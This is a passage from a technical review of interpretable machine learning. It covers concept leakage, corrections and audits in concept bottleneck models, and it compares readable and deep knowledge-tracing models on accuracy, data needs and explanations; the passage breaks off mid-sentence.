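Task leakage is extra information about the outcome, and inter-concept leakage is extra information about other concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure task leakage for one concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's score and y is the outcome. H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and I(c; y) is how much knowing c reduces it. Suppose half of all nodules are malignant, and knowing whether the margin is really spiculated allows a correct guess 80 per cent of the time for malignant and benign nodules alike. That removes 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model's score allows a correct guess 90 per cent of the time, it removes 0.53 bits, and the task leakage is 0.25. The formula for inter-concept leakage compares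 how much information two scores give about each other with how much the two true concepts give about each other.

### Requiring a score to carry only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that these models have no real bottleneck. Training requires each internal score to predict its concept, but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

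Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for each concept. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the concept's internal score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training would push the two spiculated nodules towards the same score, so the score would no longer reflect their size. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which should obscure any small differences that remain.

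The targets also give a correction a definite meaning, because "present" always corresponds to a score of 3. Ordinary models have no such fixed score, so people usually follow Koh and colleagues and enter the 95th percentile of the model's own scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left a factor off the concept list and measured how much the internal scores revealed about it beyond what the listed concepts revealed. In one data set of simple images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the missing factor was its horizontal position.

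| Model | Uncertainty about the missing factor removed | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Minimal model, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Minimal model, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Minimal model, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The strong penalty shows that the concept bottleneck model's named concepts support an accuracy of only about 25 per cent. Models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the last step did no better. The model looks excellent without the strong penalty, but almost all of its accuracy above 25 per cent came from information that was not labelled on the screen.

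Almudévar and colleagues say the drop should not count against their method. The drop is useful to an auditor, but nobody would use a model that is right only a quarter of the time. The sensible response would be to add the missing concept to the list.

The penalty had less effect on photographs. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the strong penalty reduced the leaked share from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent but also lowered accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. It removed hardly any leakage on another set of photographs. The penalty still made corrections more reliable. The ordinary model's error sometimes rose when a program corrected several concepts, while the minimal models with weak or medium penalties generally gained the most from corrections.

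### Incomplete concept lists and residual channels

A concept list is incomplete when the outcome depends on something not on it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of recognising reptiles with a list that omits scales. Most real lists are probably incomplete, because experts can't name everything they notice and labelling is expensive.

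Many developers make up for this by adding a residual channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the last step receives along with the concepts. The free neuron that brought the shortcut back into the PHQ-9 model was a residual channel of just one number. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut a list of 85 animal features to nine and tested how well models could identify 50 kinds of animal. Models restricted to yes-or-no concept values were right 68 per cent of the time, and a simple classifier given the true values of all nine features reached 76 per cent. Models with a residual channel of 20 numbers reached 92 per cent, about the same as an unconstrained network.

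In most designs, correcting a concept leaves the residual as it was, so the last step receives a corrected concept together with a residual that may still reflect the old one. Marcou and colleagues' model learns how concepts and residual numbers vary together, and uses this to update the residual after a correction. With one concept and one residual number, the rule is

change in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept score) × change in concept score

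If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's internal score by 2 raises the residual by 1. If the covariance is 0, the residual stays the same. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that a network may learn too little covariance for the update to matter.

A wide residual can make corrections almost useless. When Marcou and colleagues widened it to 500 numbers in a model with a shortened list of bird features, correcting the concepts hardly changed accuracy, although the concept scores were about as good as before. The last step could get the answer from the residual without using the concepts. Corrections worked again once training also rewarded right answers made with all the concepts corrected.

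With that reward and the 20-number residual, accuracy rose from 68 per cent to over 90 per cent when a program corrected all 22 bird features. But in this experiment every photograph of a species had the same feature labels, so a correction revealed information about the species even when the feature was hidden in the photograph. A person looking at that photograph could not have provided this information.

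### The argument that some leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when concept lists are incomplete, because users will not accept the loss of accuracy. On this view leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the unnamed part of the model contains everything about the outcome that the concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** the information about a concept that matters for the outcome is in the part of the model that a correction replaces.

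In the nodule example, a harmless design would record the spikes in one number and the size in another. Changing the first number to 1 would then not affect the information about size.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss to training, which is the error in the final prediction after a program replaces every concept score with its true value. A bird model trained this way, with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, was right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without leakage. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent model's, and correcting them still improved its predictions. The endpoint loss also had this effect on an ordinary network that had never learned to estimate concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned one neuron to each concept, and after training these neurons detected their concepts with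 an average AUC of 0.81.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the leaky and non-leaky models. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two training runs of the non-leaky model. Without the endpoint loss, only 2.0 were the same. The leaky model seems to use the named concepts in a similar way to the non-leaky one. But hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and most of the leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy presumably came from the unnamed numbers.

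The displayed scores of a model without leakage fully determine its prediction, so a person can see why a prediction was wrong even if the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete list also prevents such a model from fully explaining its predictions, but this seems to confuse explaining the prediction with explaining the right answer. In the leaky model, nobody can tell from the scores whether a prediction came from them or from the 500 other numbers. The leaky model may still be the better choice when nobody can extend the list, but it should then display how much the residual contributed, as Steerling-8B does for each word.

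### Corrections that make a prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the two conditions alone do not guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's effect also depends on the last step. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) proved how badly the guarantee can fail. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a revision of the earlier position.

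Intervention harm is the model's average error after a correction minus its average error before it. A positive value means that giving the model true information made its predictions worse on average. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every concept on the list, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some of them.

Their theorem states that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof constructs a model that stores its hidden information in encoded form. Suppose a severity score is 1 point for a visible sign plus 10 points for a hidden factor. The residual records whether the hidden factor matches the model's estimate of the sign, with each counted as present or absent, instead of recording the hidden factor directly.

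1. A patient has the sign but not the hidden factor, so the true severity is 1.
2. The model wrongly estimates that the sign is absent. The hidden factor is also absent, so the residual records "same".
3. The last step reads "sign absent, hidden factor the same" and predicts 0, which is wrong by 1 point.
4. A clinician corrects the sign to "present", but the residual still records "same". The last step now takes the hidden factor to be present as well and predicts 11, which is wrong by 10 points.

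Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large. This shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it doesn't show that real networks learn such codes. The endpoint loss would also penalise this model, because the error appears after every listed concept has been corrected. The evidence against relying on that loss comes instead from Verghese and colleagues' experiments.

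Those experiments concentrate on partial corrections because people will mostly make that kind. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a clinician with a few minutes will check two or three. The last step then receives a mixture of true and estimated values that may never have appeared in its training data. TRACE can have the same problem when a clinician corrects only one of its two tumour volumes. If the concept list is incomplete, even correcting everything on it leaves some relevant factors uncorrected.

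Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with residual channels on 80 lists of 50 concepts each, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without any special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, it lowered the error by 0.0019. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error still rose above its starting value at some point during the corrections. Harm tended to be greater when the concept list left out more of what the task required.

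To reduce this, they added a monotonic loss. During training, a program corrects a random set of concepts and then one more. The loss is the amount by which the extra correction raises the error, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.74 gives a loss of 0.04, and a fall gives a loss of 0. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and the largest partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

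These figures can overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful if the average error rises by even a hundred-millionth. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 lowers that probability by only about half a per cent of its value. But the figures can also understate the problem, because the rise is an average over many photographs and can hide large damage to a few predictions.

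### Lower harm and less help

A model that ignored every correction, as RegKT does, would have no intervention harm at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore proposed an audit in November 2026 that also counts the help:

error after correction = error before + harm − useful gain

In this formula, harm is the average increase in error, counting only the cases that got worse, and useful gain is the average decrease, counting only those that improved. Suppose one model has a harm of 0.04 and a useful gain of 0.10, and another responds half as strongly to corrections, with a harm of 0.02 and a useful gain of 0.05. The second has less harm, but corrections reduce its average error by only 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the first. A model can also appear less harmful because its initial prediction is worse, which leaves corrections less room to increase the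 error.

Lai and colleagues applied the audit to breast-ultrasound models that estimate descriptions such as a lump's shape and margin. They compared training on the average error after different corrections with training on the worst error. When harm and useful gain were measured from the same starting prediction, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. In one comparison on the BUS-BRA dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073. For one typical benign lump, correcting the shape or the margin helped the worst-case model about half as much as the model trained on average error. Correcting the calcifications harmed both models' predictions equally.

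They also repeated Verghese and colleagues' bird experiment and found almost the same reduction in harmful orders, 39.5 percentage points. But the model trained with the monotonic loss had a higher error before, during and after correction on all 80 concept lists. The difference was about 0.005 after a standard adjustment of the model's confidence. Accuracy barely changed, so the original comparison did not show the higher error.

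Lai and colleagues then shrank the response to each correction in the model without the monotonic loss, typically to about 13 per cent of its original size. The shrunken model matched the largest partial harm of the model trained with the loss, and had a lower error throughout. The monotonic loss still left fewer harmful orders (45 per cent against 61), so it does more than shrink the response. In a separate test with a fixed starting prediction, the monotonic loss kept only 8.5 per cent of the harm from a first correction and 9.3 per cent of the gain. A clinician using such a model would find that corrections rarely made its predictions worse, largely because they rarely changed them much.

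One possible cause is that the monotonic loss penalises every photograph whose error rises after a correction, even when the correction helps on average. A network can easily reduce that penalty by responding less to corrections.

The medical results need some caution because, for every description in BUS-BRA, the models were right less often than if they had always given the most common answer. Corrections might work differently with better models. A separate test on 146 new cases found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Comparing models from one shared starting prediction also doesn't show which complete model is better, and one of Lai and colleagues' comparisons reversed when they used the other model's starting prediction.

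### Concepts added to a finished network

Developers often have a trained network but no concept labels for their own images. They can freeze the network, add a layer that turns its internal numbers into concept scores, and train a new last step on those scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that high accuracy is no evidence that such scores mean anything. Models that used enough random combinations of the internal numbers as "concepts" were almost as accurate as models with real concept names.

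This is possible because the last step can recover the original numbers. For example, if a network's internal numbers are a and b, and two meaningless concepts have the scores 2a + b and a − b, adding the scores gives 3a, from which we can work out a and then b. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer random concepts than internal numbers can be enough, because the internal numbers usually vary in only a limited number of ways.

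They then tested real concept names on drawings of 36 simple objects, such as a red striped square. For each model, they compared the learned last step with the correct rule, which identifies an object from its shape, colour and texture. This rule works only if the scores mean what they are supposed to.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores right | Learned last step right | Correct rule right |
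|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from an automatic object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned last step hides the failures by adapting to them. If the score for "red" is always high for blue objects, the last step learns to treat "red" as blue, but a person reading the score is misled. This can happen even when the score contains no hidden information, so Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from leakage.

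Random labelling errors largely cancel out in training, but systematic ones do not. If a program labels every stretch of water "boat", the network learns to identify water as a boat. The detector's 4 per cent is extreme because its makers trained it on photographs and these were geometric drawings. The same kind of error could still occur when a developer uses a general-purpose program to label medical scans.

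Moreau and colleagues also used machine-made labels. A language model wrote 195 concepts for news articles, and other programs scored how closely each article and its picture matched each concept. An early version of their model gave "athletic performance" different typical scores for articles on food, music and technology, though none of these topics has much to do with athletics. The model's last step could use those differences to recognise the topic.

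They added their measure of task leakage to the training error as a penalty. The penalty reduced average task leakage by 73 per cent, from 0.279 to 0.075, and lowered accuracy only from 98.2 to 98.0 per cent. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the penalty did not target it. Their model was the only one of four that consistently improved as they corrected more concepts.

But each "correction" replaced the model's score with another program's score. The experiment measured leakage only as information beyond those scores, so it treated any extra information already in them as part of the concept. It therefore shows that the penalty works relative to a given set of labels, and a person would still have to check whether the labels are right.

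### Tests an overseer could run

The quickest check for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the last step and see whether accuracy falls. In the nodule example, both scores become 1 and the model can no longer distinguish the two nodules. Accuracy can also fall without leakage, because a score of 0.55 may reflect real uncertainty about whether the sign is present, which rounding discards. The check also misses any information that reaches the last step through a residual channel.

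An auditor can also collect cases in which clinicians recorded the same findings, and check whether the model's scores still separate good outcomes from bad. This can detect leakage that Moreau and colleagues' formula misses. Suppose a "spiculation" score tracks only nodule size, and size predicts malignancy exactly as well as spiky margins do. The formula then gives a leakage of zero, but among nodules with equally spiky margins, the malignant ones would still score higher. For Deep-IRT, whose ability score can absorb part of a question's difficulty, the equivalent check is whether one pupil's ability score changes from question to question within the same skill. The medical check needs expert ratings and many matching cases, and it misses leaked information that is unrelated to the outcome, such as which hospital made the scan.

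If the profession already has a rule, such as the RANO thresholds, an auditor can apply it to the model's scores in place of the learned last step. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the scores don't measure what they are named for. But the rule itself may cause the drop, as the RANO thresholds partly did in TRACE.

To check concept scores on new images that no one has labelled, a developer can train a small classifier to tell those images apart from the ones on which the model learned its concepts. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the developer can trust the scores. For the drawings Schmalwasser and colleagues used, the classifier's success had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors in the scores. The check cannot detect labels that were systematically wrong from the start.

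An auditor can test a model with a residual channel by replacing one patient's residual with another's while keeping the first patient's concept scores fixed. If many predictions change, the displayed concepts alone do not determine the prediction. If few change, information may still be leaking through the concept scores themselves. The test would be useful for TRACE's embeddings because TRACE's guarantee does not cover them.

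The most realistic test is to have clinicians or teachers correct the two or three values they would normally check, and to record the error before correction, the harm and the useful gain. Lai and colleagues' results show why all three are necessary. This test can show whether corrections help, but not what produced the uncorrected predictions. For example, Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model responded well to corrections but also relied on 500 unnamed numbers.

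## What legibility costs in accuracy, labels and scope

Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model with 500 unnamed numbers was far more accurate than a model limited to 22 named concepts. Better training might narrow such a gap, but a short list of concepts also limits how accurate any predictor that uses only those concepts can be.

### The most that a list of concepts can predict

Suppose radiologists describe 1,000 lung nodules by two yes-or-no concepts, and later tests show which nodules are malignant. The numbers are invented.

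| Spiky edge | Lobed outline | Nodules | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 400 | 10% |
| no | yes | 200 | 40% |
| yes | no | 200 | 60% |
| yes | yes | 200 | 90% |

A program that receives only these two answers must make the same prediction for every nodule in a row. Its accuracy is highest if it predicts "benign" for the top two rows and "malignant" for the bottom two. These predictions are correct for 360, 120, 120 and 180 nodules, or 78 per cent of the total. Enlarging the program's last step, even to a billion parameters, cannot raise that percentage.

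Suppose that in the third row the malignant nodules are exactly those wider than a centimetre. A network that takes the scan as input can use width to classify all 200 correctly, which raises its accuracy to 86 per cent. Adding width to the list of concepts would let a model limited to those concepts reach the same accuracy.

Concepts c that a network calculates from an input x can't contain more information about the outcome y than x does, because calculation can't create information. Formally, I(c; y) ≤ I(x; y). A clinician's corrections are an exception, since they can add facts that were never in the scan. Even perfect corrections wouldn't change the 78 per cent limit, though, because it already assumes that both answers are correct.

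These limits describe the best possible predictor, and a network trained on limited data usually falls short of its own limit. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) reports about 250,000 adjustable values for DKT with 50 skills, against 200 for BKT. With few pupils, DKT can easily fit chance patterns in the data. BKT has far fewer values to fit, so it is less likely to go wrong if its assumptions are roughly right. Structure can also help when conditions change, as it did when the PHQ-9 model moved to users from other forums, because the named scores may not carry the information needed for a shortcut that works in only one place.

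### Rudin's argument and the case against it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful columns, once the data have been properly prepared.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but three short rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Because the COMPAS form is so long, mistyping just 1 per cent of entries would put at least one error in about 73 per cent of forms.

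Legibility can raise accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Because the team could read its models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these significantly improved accuracy.

Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates this rule with the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that it would leave very few black boxes in use. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems more workable, since nobody can prove that a better interpretable model doesn't exist.

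The argument against constraints is that they discard real signal. Rudin's strongest examples are tables with meaningful columns, but an x-ray or a year of exercise answers has no such columns until somebody creates them. Rudin replies that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues' results support this for knee x-rays but not for bird photos. Yu and colleagues write that interpretable models in education "often sacrifice prediction performance", but give no figures. Among the designs described above, Deep-IRT matched its unconstrained counterpart and RegKT slightly beat its own. The PHQ-9 model did worse on familiar data but better on some new data, and models that used written summaries of pupils mostly scored a few points lower.

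In *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) see no compelling reason to use one model for every purpose. A tutoring company could avoid choosing between accuracy and legibility by using an accurate black box to select exercises and a readable model to improve the course. That may suit the company, but the model the teacher can read would not be the one selecting the exercises.

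### Classical models with more freedom

Knowledge tracing is a good test of these arguments because researchers have compared readable and unreadable models on the same answers for a decade. Khajah and colleagues suspected that DKT could capture four patterns that BKT could not: recent answers matter more than old ones, the order of mixed exercises matters, skills overlap, and some pupils are stronger overall than others. They then added three extensions to BKT to capture them.

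**Forgetting** gives the pupil a chance F of losing a skill at each step. If F is 0.05 and a pupil does two decimals exercises between two fractions exercises, there are three chances to forget, and the total is 1 − 0.95³, or 0.14. Classic BKT has no such route. Take the fractions pupil whose estimate had reached 0.989 after three right answers. Three wrong answers would lower it to 0.27, but only because the model now concludes that the pupil probably never had the skill. (Khajah and colleagues write that a long run of mistakes can't change the model's verdict at all, which is too strong.)

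**Ability** lowers the slip rate and raises the guess rate for stronger pupils. **Skill discovery** regroups exercises that behave alike, starting from the experts' labels. With all three extensions, BKT had these AUCs:

| Data | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated pupils | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Engineering statics | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish exercises | 0.846 | 0.836 |

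Adding forgetting alone raised BKT's AUC on ASSISTments from 0.73 to 0.83. Nearly a third of the gap between DKT and BKT that Piech and colleagues originally reported on that dataset seems to have come from calculating AUC differently for the two models. The ASSISTments figures come from data later found to contain duplicates, so the other three rows are better evidence, and they show no consistent advantage for DKT. Khajah and colleagues conclude that DKT succeeds because it is flexible, not because it discovers new representations of knowledge.

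The extensions make the model less legible and slower to train. A teacher can understand a forgetting rate, but a skill that a program has discovered is an unnamed group of exercises. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* objects to the extended model for this reason. On ASSISTments, letting the program regroup individual exercises produced an AUC of 0.90. This may be due to the duplicates rather than to giving up the experts' labels, because grouping by exercise puts the copies of one answer next to each other in the same sequence. Gervet and colleagues found that the extended model took days to train on large data sets, compared with under two minutes for DKT.

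### How much data a deep model needs

Gervet and colleagues compared the main approaches on nine data sets. Their best readable model was a logistic regression, which adds up a pupil's ability, the question's difficulty and the logarithms of the numbers of past right and wrong answers, both on the skill and overall. It had the highest AUC on four data sets, and DKT had the highest on the other five.

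The size of the data set explained much of the pattern. On answers from Squirrel AI, a mathematics tutor, DKT overtook the logistic regression once the training data reached about a million answers, but with all the data it led by only 0.772 to 0.765. However, the number of answers can be a poor guide to which model does better. The logistic regression did better on an algebra data set with 1.8 million answers, where only about four students had tried a typical question. DKT led by 0.829 to 0.819 on the statics data, which had 189,297 answers but 136 students on a typical question.

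The clearest loss from a constraint was on the 2017 ASSISTments data, where DKT scored 0.770 and the logistic regression 0.714. A small neural network using similar counts reached 0.761, so much of the gap seems to come from requiring the contributions to be additive rather than from missing information. The data set included repeated attempts at the same question. When Gervet and colleagues kept only first attempts, DKT's lead shrank from 0.056 to 0.016. The signal lost to the constraint here is mostly about repeated attempts, and a designer who knew this could add a feature for them.

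On the Spanish exercises, which had thousands of answers per pupil, DKT stopped improving after about 1,000 because a recurrent network struggles to retain old information. A simple count of right answers still includes the earliest ones.

### Simpler last steps and better features

Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, looked at where in DKT the complexity is needed. They point out that its last step has the form

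P(correct) = σ(h_t · v_s + w_s)

where h_t is the hidden state, v_s is a learned list of numbers for skill s, and w_s is that skill's easiness. This is the formula for item response theory with several abilities in place of one. They then compressed the hidden state into a single number, and added one number each for the question, the skill and the pupil's past successes and failures.

| Data | DKT | One-number last step | Logistic regression, no network |
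|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (536 pupils, 20 questions) | 0.844 | 0.944 | 0.918 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.748 |
| Berkeley online course | 0.751 | 0.778 | 0.775 |

The simpler last step outperformed DKT's on every data set and is easier to read. The comparison is not quite fair, because DKT's last step did not receive the counts of successes and failures. The simpler step also leaves the recurrent network in place, so a teacher's correction would last for only one forecast, as in Deep-IRT. The last column shows that removing the network altogether worsened the result by at most 0.003 on the two large data sets and improved it on ASSISTments.

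*Enhanced Interpretable Knowledge Tracing for Students' Performance Prediction with Human-understandable Feature Space* (Minn and Nkambou, 2025) improves the inputs instead. Its model uses five features: the skill, BKT's estimate of mastery, the problem's difficulty, the pupil's success rate on that skill, and the pupil's success rate on problems of similar difficulty. The model uses tables, which anyone can inspect, to look up how common each value is among right and wrong answers, taking one related feature into account each time. It then multiplies the results.

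Its AUC was 0.801 on ASSISTments 2009, 0.773 on ASSISTments 2012 and 0.848 on an algebra data set, compared with 0.721, 0.713 and 0.784 for DKT. AKT-R, a stronger deep model, scored 0.767, 0.777 and 0.845. This is good evidence that a readable model can predict about as well as deep models, though part of DKT's deficit arises because it normally receives no information about individual problems.

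Readable features can still be misread. Minn and Nkambou calculate "difficulty" by putting a problem's success rate on a ten-level scale, so by their formula a high difficulty means an easy problem. They also describe the links between features as causal, but the arrows in their diagram run from effect to cause, from the correct answer to the pupil's mastery.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

The ranking of attention-based networks, which include Transformers, clearly depends on the set-up. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) reports that they get the best results on current benchmarks. Gervet and colleagues had earlier found that one such network performed worse than DKT on all nine data sets, and Padi and colleagues found in 2026 that three of them performed worse than DKT, though without tuning any model.

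The most careful recent comparison is Saputra's (2026) *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*. On the corrected ASSISTments 2009 data, a recurrent network reached an AUC of 0.732, and a version of PFA that also counted answers on other skills reached 0.695. But the network could use the order of the answers and PFA could not. Saputra then gave every model the same last 20 answers from pupils in the 2015 data. The recurrent network scored 0.699, and a logistic regression scored 0.705 with three extra features: the latest answer, the latest result on the current skill and how long ago that result came. The lead is tiny and comes from one data split and one training run, so it doesn't show that the more readable model is better. But the comparison suggests that much of the network's usual advantage comes from information that a designer can supply through those three features.

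Some of the deep models' advantage also comes before a pupil has practised a skill. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that deep models may owe part of their lead to better initial predictions. Saputra's figures from an older copy of the 2009 data fit this, with the recurrent network beating standard PFA by 0.073 on a pupil's first question on a skill and by 0.048 on later ones. On the first question, PFA has no past answers on the skill to count, while the network can use the pupil's other work.

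Class imbalance makes some of these scores look better than they are. In Padi and colleagues' 2012 data, pupils answered 70 per cent of questions correctly, so a program that always predicts "correct" has an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for DKT. Average precision can be inflated in the same way. In Saputra's test, giving every answer the same probability scored 0.67. AUC is not inflated by such constant predictions. Accuracy is even less useful when the outcome of interest is rare. A detector that never reports gaming would be right on 93 per cent of Pinto and Paquette's clips.

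AUC measures only the order of the forecasts, so it also misses errors in the probabilities themselves. Those errors matter to a teacher when a rule moves pupils on at a fixed probability. Saputra ran BKT with four parameters set by hand. It ranked answers better than each skill's average success rate did (0.67 against 0.62), but its probabilities differed from the real success rates by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1 or 2 for the simple averages.

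### Explaining the model afterwards

A developer can avoid many design constraints by training whichever model predicts best and explaining it later. Padi and colleagues tested such explanations in September 2026, but on boosted trees rather than a neural network. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. Theirs used 13 named features, such as the pupil's recent accuracy and the time since the last practice. They had planned to compare these explanations with explanations of deep networks, but abandoned the comparison because the two kinds shared only five broad themes.

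Padi and colleagues directly measured how much accuracy a more legible model loses. A logistic regression with the same 13 features had an AUC of 0.754 on the 2009 data and 0.756 on the 2012 data, while the trees had 0.786 and 0.777. The type of model affected accuracy much less than the information it received. When the trees were limited to the inputs DKT receives, they scored 0.717 and 0.697, close to DKT's 0.720 and 0.700.

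The explanations use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Suppose a model forecasts 0.70 for an unknown pupil and question, 0.60 if it uses only the question's difficulty, 0.50 if it uses only the pupil's past accuracy, and 0.30 if it uses both. Difficulty lowers the forecast by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.20 if it is added second, so its share is the average, −0.15. The same calculation gives past accuracy a share of −0.25, and the two shares add up to the full change of −0.40.

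Padi and colleagues checked whether the overall ranking of features by Shapley values was stable and faithful. The rankings hardly changed between groups of pupils, with correlations of 0.99 or more. To test faithfulness, they removed features and retrained the model. On the 2012 data, removing the top five features cut the AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, while removing five at random cut it to 0.750 on average. Two simpler ranking methods did about as well, so the result supports using a sensible ranking, but not Shapley values in particular.

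This is more checking than most explanations get, but it tests a weaker kind of faithfulness than an overseer needs. If two features carry the same information, a model retrained without one of them may perform just as well, even though the original model relied on it heavily. The tests also covered only the ranking for all pupils together. One pupil with no right answers in 21 attempts got a forecast of 0.11, which the method plausibly attributed mainly to poor recent accuracy and poor accuracy on the skill. Padi and colleagues say they did not test whether explanations for individual pupils, which are what a teacher would see, are stable or faithful.

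Rudin's more basic objection is that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. Shapley values avoid part of this criticism because they are calculated from the model itself and add up exactly to the difference between its prediction and a baseline. But they are still a summary, and credit can be divided between related features in more than one defensible way.

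They also give a teacher little to correct, because recent accuracy is a recorded fact and the trees contain no estimate of mastery that a teacher could overrule. The method seems more useful to developers. When Padi and colleagues first calculated difficulty, they accidentally let each answer influence its own input. The AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.63, and a removal test exposed the fault.

### Labels, skill tables and upkeep

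Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work, because somebody has to decide what counts as interpretable in a given field and then solve a harder optimisation problem. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, the analyst's time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model. This argument is persuasive for a cancer diagnosis but less so for a weekly homework app.

Expert labels can be the largest expense. Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays needed about 364,000 concept values. At an assumed five seconds each, a radiologist would need roughly 500 hours to label them, not counting second opinions. Machine-made labels are much cheaper, but Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments showed how a systematic labelling error can change what a concept score means.

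In education the equivalent is the table that links questions to skills, which in the Squirrel AI data covered 20,201 questions and 742 skills. Gervet and colleagues found that experts' skill labels added little predictive power on most data sets. A school that pays for such a table is therefore mostly buying skill names that teachers can use, and should judge it on that basis. Adapting the model to each subject by hand also requires expertise in statistics, the subject and the science of learning, as *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* argues. The paper proposes automating part of the search.

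Yu and colleagues warn that developers who concentrate on efficiency may neglect later maintenance, such as updating the system when the curriculum changes. If a school splits "adding fractions" into fractions with the same denominator and fractions with different ones, somebody must retag every affected question, and the developer must estimate each pupil's two new scores from old answers. Similarly, if the RANO committee raised the threshold for progression from 25 to 30 per cent, a developer could change TRACE's formula in one line, but its learned classifier would still be trained on the old flags, and the experts' labels would still follow the old criteria. An unconstrained network would also need new labels and training, but with TRACE the developer could at least start from the written threshold.

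### What the borrowed model leaves out

Every borrowed model rules some cases out in advance. Psychologists have found that pupils learn more when exercises on two skills alternate than when all the exercises on one skill come first. Classic BKT cannot distinguish the two orders because it first separates the answers by skill. Extensions can repair such gaps one at a time, but only after somebody suspects them. Khajah and colleagues concede that building DKT didn't require an analysis of how pupils learn. This is probably the best argument for an unconstrained network, since it can use patterns that no expert thought to include.

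One advantage of a written model is that people can see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, because the formula is secret. A teacher who reads BKT's update rule can see that its only evidence is whether each answer was right or wrong.

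## What teachers and clinicians do with a legible model

A teacher who can read a model will not necessarily teach better with it. Khalid and colleagues tested this with simulated students. In one experiment, a program used BKT, PFA or DKT to choose each student's next task and decide when to stop. In another, 12 teachers made those decisions while viewing the model's output.

### A program teaching simulated students

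Each simulated student had two skills, both starting at an ability of 0, and had mastered the material once both exceeded 1.5. Tasks 1 and 2 trained one skill each. Tasks 3 and 4 trained both, and task 3 was the easiest of the four. After a task, every skill that it trained rose by

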